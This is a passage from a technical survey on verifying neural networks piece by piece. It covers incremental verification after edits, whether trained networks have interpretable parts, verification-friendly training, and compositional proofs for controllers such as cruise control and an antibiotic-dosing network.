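Relying on the old tree can also misdirect the search. In a second example, Zhang and colleagues change the weights differently, and the most suspicious leaf contains no counterexample. A greedy version of Olive keeps searching below that leaf and needs six calls, while a balanced version that sometimes tries less suspicious leaves needs four.

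For the evaluation, five networks were altered by quantisation and by weight pruning, which sets some weights to zero. This gave 15 new networks and 1,445 verification problems. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on problems with counterexamples and about equally fast on the rest, so it is most useful for a developer who suspects that an update has broken something.

### Whether a local edit stays local

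Incremental verification works well for ordinary software partly because programmers usually change a small part of a large program. But most network updates change weights in many layers at once, as Ugare and colleagues point out.

Changing one number can change a network's output on a large share of its inputs. The new bias in the |x − y| network enters only h2, but it changes the output wherever x − y is less than 0.1, which is about 60% of the unit square. In a deeper network, it could also change every later neuron that depends on h2. In the |x − y| network, no output moves by more than 0.1 and the original output is never above 1, so an upper limit of 1.2 still holds after the edit, but a limit of 1 fails at the input (0, 1), where the output is now 1.1.

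Ugare and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee for edits to the last layer. Let c be the vector of weights with which the property combines the outputs, and let m be the margin by which the old tree proves the property. Let η be an upper limit on the length of the vector entering the last layer. If the edit changes the last layer's weight matrix by at most δ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the quantity in the property falls by at most ‖c‖ · δ · η. The old tree therefore still proves the property if

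δ ≤ m / (‖c‖ · η).

The earlier layers guarantee the limit η, which stays valid because they have not changed. An edit to one of them could invalidate η, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Most methods that handle changed networks reuse the history of a search, such as which splits helped or where a violation seemed close, rather than facts about what part of the network computes. Fischer and colleagues' templates do record such facts. A template concerns only the layers after it, so it would remain valid if the earlier layers changed, and the verifier would only have to check whether the new values still fit inside it. Fischer and colleagues kept their networks fixed. A 2022 method by Ugare, Singh and Misailovic adapts templates to changed networks, but only for certain kinds of input change and with incomplete verifiers.

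A proof in blocks, like those of CoVeNN, could in principle be reused in the same way. If one block is edited, only that block needs checking again, as with the two components of the communication channel. The rest of the proof still holds if the edited block maps the box before it into the box after it.

Whether an earlier proof can be reused after an edit depends on how far the boxes extend beyond the ranges the verifier can prove. In Duong and colleagues' example, the final box for n21 was exactly the range that the verifier could prove. If an edit shifted n21 by 0.5, the sampled values would still be well inside the box, but the provable range might extend past its edge. A wider box would allow for such edits, but the verifier might then be unable to prove the property for the next block.

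## Whether the parts of a trained network have a meaning of their own

The fifth premise is that the parts of a network compute something a person can identify and state as a condition. But training adjusts all the weights together until the final output is right, and does not require the intermediate values to represent anything.

### Layers, regions and subtasks

A "part" of a network can be a layer or block in its wiring, a linear region of its input space, or a subtask of its overall function. In the |x − y| network these coincide. One ReLU computes how far x exceeds y, the other computes how far y exceeds x, and each is on in its own triangle. But the network g(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x − y) + y − x computes the same function on the same two regions with a single ReLU. No neuron in it computes how far y exceeds x. The term y − x gives that amount when y is larger, but it is also present when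 x is larger, where the ReLU term offsets it. A function and its regions are therefore not enough to determine where the wiring performs a given subtask, or whether it does so at all.

CoVeNN divides a network by its wiring, and a decision structure lists the regions on which the network is linear. Schlüter and colleagues call for a semantics-aware division, which requires identifying subtasks. Linear regions are a poor substitute for subtasks, because each region depends on the ReLUs in every layer, and images of a 9 can fall into a very large number of regions.

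### The same function with different values at the boundary

Suppose the earlier part of a network ends with an affine map and the later part begins with one. Take any invertible matrix A, multiply the values at the boundary by A, and let the later part begin by multiplying by A⁻¹. The two cancel:

N2(A⁻¹ · (A · N1(x))) = N2(N1(x)).

The neighbouring affine maps can absorb both matrices, so only their weights change. The |x − y| network, cut after its two ReLUs, gives an example. The last column shows the upper bound on the output that follows from the exact range of each boundary value:

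| Values at the boundary | Later part computes | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) | Bound from a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | h1 + h2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| p = 3h1 + 2h2, q = 4h1 + 3h2 | q − p | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 4 |
| s = h1 + h2, d = h1 − h2 | s | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1 |

All three networks output |x − y|. In the original, each boundary value has an obvious meaning. In the second version both values are mixtures, and the box is twice as loose. In the third, s is |x − y| itself and d is x − y, so the values are readable again and a box is enough. (As with the condition h1 + h2 ≤ 1, this only moves the work to the earlier part.)

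A ReLU restricts this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Reordering neurons or multiplying them by positive numbers has the same effect before a ReLU as after it, but mixing them does not. For example, adding 1 and −1 and then applying the ReLU gives 0, while applying the ReLU to each and then adding gives 1. Individual ReLU neurons are therefore less arbitrary than the values between two affine maps.

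Training also removes some of the freedom, though it does not necessarily choose the most readable version. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two linear layers to reproduce their input from noisy examples. If the first layer multiplies by A and the second by A⁻¹, the task is solved for every invertible A. The simplest solution leaves the input unchanged in both layers. The architecture makes this easy because each layer adds its input to its output, so it only has to learn weights of zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, usually found a different solution. When the noise was equally strong in all directions, the first layer became a rotation or reflection. When the noise was uneven, the layer also stretched the input by the fourth root of the noise variance in each direction, so 16 times the variance meant twice the stretch. Training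 did drive the weights to zero when each weight matrix was written as a product of two matrices.

The split therefore depended on label noise and on how the weights were parametrised, even though the function to be learned was always the same. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that deep linear networks trained this way learn the same representation up to rotation and scaling, even if their depths and widths differ. Rotations and reflections still affect verification. The first and third rows of the table differ by a reflection and scaling, but a box works in only one of them. Both results concern linear networks, so they provide little evidence about how much representations can vary in networks with ReLUs.

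### Whether joint training blurs the designers' structure

Schlüter and colleagues claim in one sentence of their conclusion that joint training blurs the division between sub-networks, but they do not test it. The architecture still contains the sub-networks, but each may no longer do the job it was meant for. Schlüter's thesis gives the example of a self-driving car. A classic system has separate subsystems for detecting the environment and controlling the speed, whereas a network trained end to end connects the sensors directly to the engine and develops its own intermediate representations. The thesis describes such representations as distributed, non-linear and sub-symbolic (they do not match human concepts one to one). A decision structure removes the first two obstacles to interpretation but leaves the third, because its tests are still weighted sums of raw inputs.

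One way to look for structure in a trained network is to check whether its neurons form groups with strong internal connections and weak connections to each other. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) divided each trained network's neurons into 12 groups and measured what share of each group's connection weight went to other groups. Because a few large weights can produce clusters by chance, they compared each network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer.

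The results were mixed. Six large image classifiers, including versions of VGG and ResNet, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller fully connected networks were often more clusterable than all 50 of their copies if they had been trained with pruning or with dropout, which switches off random neurons. But VGG networks trained on small colour photographs were typically no more clusterable than their copies, unless they had been trained with both. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Only one of its ten networks trained on such photographs was more clusterable than all 320 shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than every copy.

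One of Filan and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing the claim about joint training. They trained networks to add the digits in two side-by-side images and output the last digit of the sum. The obvious way to divide this task is to read each digit separately and then combine them. These networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs showing the same digit when each network was compared with its shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. Subtasks in the data thus seem to affect the wiring somewhat, but far from enough to divide it cleanly.

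Clusters in the wiring may also have no function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) points out that modularity in the graph-theoretic sense differs from what engineers mean by a functional module. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network to be clusterable reduced its accuracy without giving the clusters task-related roles. The same study found that modules trained densely specialised but came to depend on one another, which resembles the blurring that Schlüter and colleagues describe.

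### Functions spread over many neurons

A neuron can take part in several computations, so looking for specialised neurons may miss a division between functions that does exist. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for a change of basis, either a rotation or a more general invertible linear map, that puts two functions in separate coordinates. A change of basis can also hide such a division.

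Their clearest test used recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Saha and colleagues switched off the coordinates assigned to one task and checked whether only that task suffered. Their score rewards selective damage and penalises damage to the other task:

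| Activation function | Single neurons | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, no group of neurons was specific to one task, but the two tasks were still partly separable. The softplus network already had specialised neurons. This is encouraging for ReLU networks, although the two tasks share no computation and so should be easy to separate. Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in vision models, and syntax from meaning in language models. For these models, they checked which images or sentences lay close together in each subspace, which is weaker evidence than switching a subspace off.

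A verifier could use such a subspace, because a linear map turns a range for one coordinate into linear inequalities on the neurons. But the subspace shows only where information about a task lies, and a boundary condition must also specify which values can occur there. The separation was also incomplete and measured only on samples, whereas a proof must cover every permitted input.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) also supports the blurring claim. It compared two networks that produce the same picture of a skull from pixel coordinates, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient training. Each neuron's role is visible because its values over all inputs can be displayed as an image. In the trained network, information about one concept was split into separate pieces, and unrelated concepts influenced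 each other. The evolved network largely avoided this. A boundary condition about a split concept would have to mention every piece. The paper presents its view as a hypothesis based on very small networks with activations such as sines and Gaussians, and does not claim that gradient training must have this effect. By contrast, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) found task-specific groups of weights in a jointly trained ReLU network, though it used a training penalty that favours sparse weights.

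Much recent work on circuits (the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour) in language models starts by redescribing the neurons' values as combinations of "features" that are easier to interpret. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) did this for a small model that writes children's stories. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total for a given neuron and input. When the researchers kept only that feature at each neuron, the layer they tested retained 10% of its performance. Choosing the features differently raised the 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, so part of the mixing of features at each neuron came from the description rather than the network.

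### Proofs built from an explanation

Understanding what a network's parts compute should make proofs about it shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on a toy task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

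Each network has a single attention head, which forms a weighted average of information from the four positions. Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm by examining the weights. When a number increases by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the average, and the network then copies it to the output. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the attention head have little effect.

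To turn this into a proof, they devised 102 strategies. Each combines a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy with a mathematical argument that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The proof for a particular network consists of this argument and the record of running the program, so a faster program gives a shorter proof.

The brute-force strategy checks all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A "cubic" strategy checks only on the order of 64³ cases. Attention computes an average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can be no worse than the worst of them repeated. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The "sub-cubic" strategies also use the explanation of the attention to group all numbers sufficiently far below the largest, and they assume the worst case for the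 group.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, dependent terms bounded separately | 2^21 | 2^13 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main pattern | 2^22 | 2^12 | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | 2^22 | 2^12 | 28.4% |

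The number of unexplained dimensions is how many values one would still have to look up to predict the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, so more compact proofs reflected more understanding of the network. But shorter proofs also guaranteed less, because the explanation is only approximately true and the program must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better.

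The fourth row of the table shows that bounding two terms separately ignores their shared dependence, as interval arithmetic did with h1 and h2. Moving that dependence into one term before bounding raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

### Small errors that add up

The matrix that determines attention is a product of several smaller matrices. One pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each factor separately, without multiplying them, would take less computation. But the error bound must then cover the case where the small errors in the factors combine in the worst possible way. This makes the bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy is then too low to be useful.

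Ten errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it includes an argument about the signs. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case, which, unlike a proof, would not rule out every exception.

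These networks are small transformers without ReLUs, and their attention is not piecewise linear, so decision structures do not apply to them. The difficulty with errors carries over, because it arises whenever one bounds parts separately and combines the bounds. The basic method, which takes its steps from an explanation and checks them with a sound program, does not depend on attention either.

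Two follow-up studies confirm this on networks with ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. The attention in these models is constant, so they are essentially a layer of 512 ReLUs between affine maps. The layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle. A neuron therefore has a clear role, but only as one term of a sum. Yip and colleagues used this explanation to bound the approximation error without trying every input. For the four main frequencies in their model, the proved bounds on the relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.05.

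Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden ReLU layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that exactly follows their explanation of how the trained networks do this, then bounds how far the real network can deviate from it. The real network's answer is guaranteed to be right if the idealised network's margin exceeds that bound. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for roughly half. On inspection, the explanation did not hold for 45 networks, although all 100 had been trained on the same task. An older explanation of the same task gave no useful guarantee for any network.

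*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is. A good bound is strong evidence for the explanation, but Wu and colleagues note that a poor bound is only weak evidence against it, because translating the explanation into a proof may have made the bound looser than necessary.

All these tasks have a known mathematical answer and few enough inputs to try them all, and people worked out each explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to automate the process for the story-writing model. To bound the error at each layer, it multiplies the previous layer's bound by the most that the current layer can stretch a difference, then adds the error from whatever the features fail to explain there. If every layer could triple a difference, multiplication alone would turn an error of 0.01 into a bound of about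 590 after ten layers. The method gives useful bounds for individual layers but no useful bound for the whole model.

### Proofs through boundaries that mean nothing

One can object that verification does not need meaningful parts. A boundary condition has to be provable for the earlier part of the network and sufficient for the later part, whether or not it has a meaning. CoVeNN uses only plain ranges of numbers, and Wu and colleagues' program stays sound even when given a false explanation, although the bound it produces is worse.

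The results on the largest-number task partly support this objection. The cubic strategy uses little beyond the architecture and the way averages behave, yet it reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and still guarantees 95.3%. Using the full explanation reduces the computation by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. But the cubic strategy's computation grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position, so it would be infeasible for a vocabulary of 50,000 words instead of 64 numbers. Understanding should therefore matter more as networks grow, if it can be made accurate enough.

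A condition inside a network is harder for a person to write if the values there have no clear meaning. Local robustness avoids this problem because it compares final labels. A requirement such as "slow down whenever there is a pedestrian ahead" can serve as a condition inside a network only if some quantity there reliably indicates pedestrians. A developer who wants to replace one part and keep the proof of the next faces the same problem. A box at the boundary gives proven bounds on the old part's outputs, but it does not specify what the new part is supposed to compute.

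## Boundaries laid down in advance by training, architecture or specification

A developer who cannot find usable boundaries in a trained network can try to impose them beforehand. Schlüter and colleagues suggested three ways to reduce the size of decision structures, but did not test them: removing the noise left by training, making small changes with controllable effects, and reinforcing the structure the designers intended. Later work has mostly pursued the same goals through other methods, such as penalties during training, special architectures, and conditions on what passes between a network and the system around it.

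### Deleting a neuron at a known cost

The first two remedies can work together. Suppose that training had produced a version of the |x − y| network with a third neuron:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + 0.01 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

The third neuron contributes almost nothing to the output, but its boundary x = 0.5 crosses the diagonal, so the unit square has four linear regions instead of two. Since ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5 on the square, deleting the neuron changes the output by at most 0.005. An upper bound proved for the smaller network therefore holds for the original after adding 0.005. The smaller network never exceeds 1, so the original never exceeds 1.005.

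This also avoids the chicken-and-egg problem, because the bound of 0.005 comes from the weights, without requiring a decision structure. In a deep network, however, later layers can amplify the change, so the bound soon becomes too loose to use.

### Training ReLUs not to switch

A network can be trained to be simple rather than simplified after training. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, who identified sparse weights and stable ReLUs as two properties that make exact verification faster. To make the weights sparse, they included the sum of the weights' absolute values in the training objective, which pushes many weights towards zero, and then deleted the smallest weights.

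*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) defines a ReLU as stable for a given property if it is on for every input that satisfies the precondition, or off for every such input. A stable ReLU behaves like a linear function, so the verifier never has to split on it. If 40 of a network's 300 ReLUs are unstable, the number of possible activation patterns falls from 2^300 to 2^40.

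*Relaxation-Informed Training* turns this into a penalty. Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input. The penalty is the average over all neurons of

min(max(−L, 0), max(U, 0)),

which measures how far the nearer end of the range would have to move to make the ReLU stable. For the first ReLU of the |x − y| network, with inputs near (1, 0), it works out as follows:

| Permitted inputs | Range of x − y | Penalty |
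|---|---|---|
| Within 0.3 of (1, 0) | 0.4 to 1 | 0 |
| Within 0.6 of (1, 0) | −0.2 to 1 | 0.2 |
| The whole unit square | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Xiao and colleagues had used a smooth function that favors L and U having the same sign but does not measure the distance to stability. They added it to adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. The resulting networks had fewer unstable neurons, and an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming ran considerably faster on them.

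The stability penalty competes with what the network has to compute. If every ReLU were stable on the whole unit square, the network would be affine there, and no affine function computes XOR. Stability is less restrictive in a small neighbourhood of a training image, where the label should stay the same anyway.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) takes a similar approach and trains neurons to behave consistently when the input changes slightly. On handwritten digits, clothing images and small colour photographs, the resulting networks were easier to verify than those from other training methods at several perturbation sizes. Their accuracy under a strong attack was comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. This comparison does not show the full loss of accuracy, because adversarial training itself usually lowers accuracy on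 unaltered images.

Verification was also generally faster, but time can be a misleading measure. For one adversarially trained network, the verifier often finished early because it found that the property was false.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability* objects that such training changes the network, so the verifier never checks the original. Its method instead looks for stable neurons during verification and also uses those that are stable only within a subproblem. In the |x − y| network, for example, h2 is unstable on the whole square but always off once the verifier has fixed h1 as on. The objection matters more to someone who must assess an existing network than to a developer who is free to train a new one, as Nolte and colleagues did when they reduced each image to a few numbers and lost some accuracy.

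Stable neurons and sparse weights make proofs shorter, but they do not give any part of the network a recognisable task. Training for modularity aims to do this, but the studies described earlier had mixed results. Even when training produces a group of weights with its own task, a verifier can use the group only if someone also supplies a condition on its outputs.

### Two-level lattice networks

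An architecture can make the linear regions easy to find. A two-level lattice network computes N affine functions of the input, ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, then takes the minimum over each of several chosen sets of these functions, and finally the maximum of those minima. ReLUs can compute minima and maxima, so this is a ReLU network. Every continuous piecewise-linear function can be written in this form.

For example, a version of |x − y| that levels off at 1/2 is

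max(min(x − y, 1/2), min(y − x, 1/2)).

It has three affine functions: x − y, y − x and 1/2. The output depends on their order, which can change only where two of them are equal. This happens on the lines x − y = 1/2, x − y = 0 and x − y = −1/2, which divide the inputs into four regions:

| Region | Order of the three functions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x − y > 1/2 | y − x < 1/2 < x − y | 1/2 |
| 0 < x − y < 1/2 | y − x < x − y < 1/2 | x − y |
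| −1/2 < x − y < 0 | x − y < y − x < 1/2 | y − x |
| x − y < −1/2 | x − y < 1/2 < y − x | 1/2 |

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* applies the same idea to the general case. N affine functions have at most N(N − 1)/2 boundaries, all of which can be read directly from the weights. The algorithm then solves linear programs region by region, as it does for networks with one hidden layer. The boundaries of an ordinary deep network can't be listed this way, because the boundary of a later ReLU bends wherever an earlier one switches.

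The running time is polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else in the problem stays fixed, including the number of inputs. Adding inputs can greatly increase the number of regions. Twenty affine functions give 190 boundaries, which can divide a two-dimensional input space into up to about 18,000 regions. The maximum is about 54 million with four inputs and about 62 billion with six.

The second drawback is the size of the lattice network. Ten tent maps in a row need only 20 ReLUs but produce 1,024 different affine functions. A lattice network for the same function has to contain all 1,024, with more than 500,000 pairs to compare. Verification is polynomial in the size of the lattice network, which can be exponential in the size of the deep one. The deep network is not always smaller, since a lattice network needs each affine function only once, however many separate regions use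 it. A lattice network might therefore suit a controller that switches among a few simple rules.

The same algorithm can prove that a system never leaves a given polyhedron of states. Suppose a lattice network controls a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the network's output. The next state is then an affine function of the current state on each region, so linear programs can check whether every state in the polyhedron leads to a state that is also in it. If so, a system that starts in the polyhedron stays there. The paper's experiments include a check of this kind and confirm that the running time grows polynomially.

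### Driving one stretch of road at a time

Most physical systems are nonlinear, which makes verifying their controllers much harder. Each action affects the next input, so the verifier has to follow the loop between network and system step by step. Its overapproximations grow looser at every step, so it can verify only short periods. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides a driving task into short pieces.

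Ivanov and colleagues used a simulation of a small autonomous racing car that senses the walls with 21 laser rays. The tracks consist of straight segments and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees, and each of these five kinds of segment is a mode. They trained two controllers, one for each angle of right turn. Left turns use the same two controllers with the laser readings and steering mirrored, and straight segments use the 90-degree controller. The car has no advance information about the track, so another set of networks, the mode predictor, estimates the current mode from the laser readings.

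Each mode has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof requires two conditions:

1. From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
2. Every state in the exit region is also in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

By induction, a car that starts in an entry region completes every segment of any track built from these five kinds. The proof is an assume-guarantee chain whose components are the track segments. The values at the boundaries between segments are physical quantities, so their meaning is obvious.

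An algorithm found the regions from simulated drives. It started with the smallest boxes allowed and enlarged a box whenever a drive starting in one box ended outside the next. It would have failed if a box had to include a state from which the car crashed. The resulting entry region was 8 cm wide and 24 cm long, and allowed the heading to vary by only about a quarter of a degree. The controllers therefore have to bring the car back to almost the same line after every segment. Ivanov and colleagues designed the training rewards to encourage this, and retrained the controllers three or four times with different rewards before the proof succeeded.

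Left turns needed their own proofs, because the complete controller, including the mode predictor, may not treat left and right alike. Ivanov and colleagues divided the entry regions into small cases and verified each separately:

| Mode | Cases | Average hours per case | Hours spent on the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 5.80 | 0.31 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 7.08 | 0.35 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.22 | 0.58 |
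| 120° left | 1,000 | 11.41 | 0.53 |
| Straight, beginning | 20 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Straight, repeating stretch | 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Verifying the turns alone took about 36,500 hours summed over all cases, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each case occupied one core. Only about 5% of that time went into the networks. The rest went into the car's motion and the laser rays, since a ray that might hit either of two walls creates another case to follow. Straight segments can have any length, so the proof for them shows that the car keeps returning to a certain set of states.

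The division also helped with training. Single networks trained on a whole track never completed a lap safely, even with two layers of up to 256 neurons each, while the separate controllers learned quickly. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked.

The proof is about the simulated car and establishes no separate property of any network. It also does not split the controller into parts. In the laser readings, a distant sharp turn can look like a straight segment, so the mode predictor may select the wrong controller. Each proof of the first condition therefore has to consider the predictor together with both controllers. The networks use tanh, so they have no linear regions to exploit.

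### Deriving a network's property from a proof about the system

Ivanov and colleagues had to search for their conditions, but control theorists have already proved conditions for some systems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses those proofs. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions in each state.

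The main example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, but it permits holding speed or accelerating only when a collision would remain avoidable. One can use differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that interact with continuous motion, to prove that a car that follows the envelope never hits the car in front, however long the trip lasts.

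VerSAILLE converts this proof into a property of the network. The precondition is the proof's invariant, which describes the states from which the system is safe. The postcondition is that the envelope permits the network's action. An ordinary verifier can check this property without analysing the car's motion. If the property holds, VerSAILLE's main theorem extends the envelope's guarantee to the car when the network controls it.

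In the earlier notation, the network is N1, the physical system takes the place of N2, and the permitted actions form the boundary condition I. The envelope's proof already covers the second half of the argument, which concerns the physical system, so only the network remains to be checked.

The properties are usually not linear, though. A car that is closing at speed v and can brake at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision, so at 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared it needs 10 metres. Standard verifiers cannot handle the square. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which works in three steps:

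1. It approximates each polynomial constraint with linear ones.
2. It divides the inputs into tiles on which the same linear constraints apply, collects the forbidden outputs for each tile, and passes each tile to a standard verifier as a single query.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic takes the linear region that contains it. The network is affine there, so Mosaic can substitute that affine function into the original polynomial constraints and check whether the region contains a genuine violation.

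The third step makes the method complete, and it works only because the network is piecewise linear. The final check has no more variables than the network has inputs, however many neurons it has. The second step keeps the number of queries manageable. For one aircraft application, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while simply expanding the logical formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

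That application was a set of eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs and is used after one particular piece of earlier advice. For intruders in level flight, Mosaic proved two of the networks safe, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six were unsafe. In one example, a network advised the pilot to descend after earlier advice to climb, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

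Mosaic found the first counterexample for each unsafe network in about 2 to 83 minutes. It then listed every region containing violations, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network, in at most five and a half hours. Decision structures are meant to provide this kind of complete description. For the "do not climb" network, approximation alone would have raised false alarms, so the proof depended on the third step.

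For the two safe networks, the proof covers each piece of advice from every state in the invariant within the analysed range. The guarantee about the aircraft has no time limit, but it excludes the advice "clear of conflict" and intruders that are climbing or descending. A partial search of the excluded cases found violations even for the two safe networks.

### Joining the two proofs in a proof assistant

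Teuber and colleagues verified the envelope in one program and the network's property in another, and connected the two results by a mathematical argument on paper. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) automates the connection with Vehicle, a specification language. A user states the network's property once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, a query for a network verifier, and a statement for use in a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs that a computer checks.

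The method separates the proof into two claims. One is that the network N has a property ψ. The other is that the whole system is safe with any controller that has ψ:

ψ(N), and for every f, ψ(f) implies Φ(f),

where Φ(f) means that the system is safe when f controls it. This is the assume-guarantee rule with ψ as the assumption.

A car in a crosswind shows how much a suitable ψ can achieve. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the wind. A sensor measures its distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s′ and the previous reading s, and the car adds the output c to its velocity. ψ requires that c differ from s − 2s′ by less than 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

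To see why this is enough, let p and p′ be the previous and current positions. The car has just moved by p′ − p. Without steering or a change in the wind, it would move by the same amount again and reach 2p′ − p. With steering, it reaches

q = 2p′ − p + c.

By ψ, c equals s − 2s′ plus an error δ smaller than 1.25. The readings are s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′, where e and e′ are the sensor errors. When one substitutes these into the formula, the positions cancel, leaving

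q = e − 2e′ + δ.

This is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2 in size. A change in the wind adds at most 1, so the next position is within 3 units of the centre and the next reading within 3.25. The condition on the readings therefore holds at the next step and, by induction, at every later one. If the car starts at the centre with no velocity or wind, it never moves more than 3 units away. The proof uses no property of the network except ψ, so a developer can replace the network with another that satisfies ψ and keep the rest of the proof.

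Daggitt and colleagues carried out this proof in four proof assistants. They also used one of the four, Rocq, to verify a simulated medical device that doses an antibiotic. The network has 192 hidden neurons and chooses a dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and four facts about the patient. The property ψ is that the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause on its own stays below a safe limit. The device waits long enough between doses for each one to pass its peak, so the concentration from earlier doses can only decline after a new one. By induction, the total concentration never exceeds the limit.

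That guarantee rules out an overdose but does not show that the treatment works, because a network that always output a dose of zero would also satisfy ψ.

The combined proof depends on Vehicle and the network verifier being correct, because the proof assistant checks the argument about the system but accepts the network's property from them without checking it. Network verifiers do have bugs. Some newer ones produce proofs that a proof assistant could check, and Daggitt and colleagues expect to be able to connect them to Vehicle.

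### The price of hand-made structure

End-to-end training often outperforms systems that people have divided into parts. In image recognition and language processing, networks that learn their own intermediate representations have largely replaced pipelines of hand-designed steps. People may choose a boundary badly, and any boundary they impose may force the network to discard information it could have used.

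This objection is strongest against boundaries inside the network. A lattice architecture or a modularity penalty restricts how the network computes its answer, while a control envelope restricts only the answer itself. Within the envelope, the network can still learn to save fuel or make the ride more comfortable, and it loses performance only where it would otherwise have chosen an action the envelope forbids. Ivanov and colleagues even found that dividing the task made it easier to learn, although their networks were small.

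Boundaries chosen by people also provide a condition that someone can write down, which trained networks lack. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose such boundaries for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. The perception component would explicitly describe the surrounding objects, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it should be reliable, and it should be able to report "unknown". A monitor would switch from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one whenever it detected danger. This could preserve much of the performance of end-to-end training, because the proof would concern the simpler controller.

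Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that writing these conditions down does not prove them. The successful proofs all concern inputs with a clear physical meaning, such as distances, speeds and drug concentrations. Ivanov and colleagues could calculate the laser readings from the shape of the track, but they still used only 21 of the sensor's 1,081 rays because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of rays. No comparable formula describes which camera images contain a pedestrian, so the boundary condition for a camera may be easy to state in words but impossible to give to a verifier.

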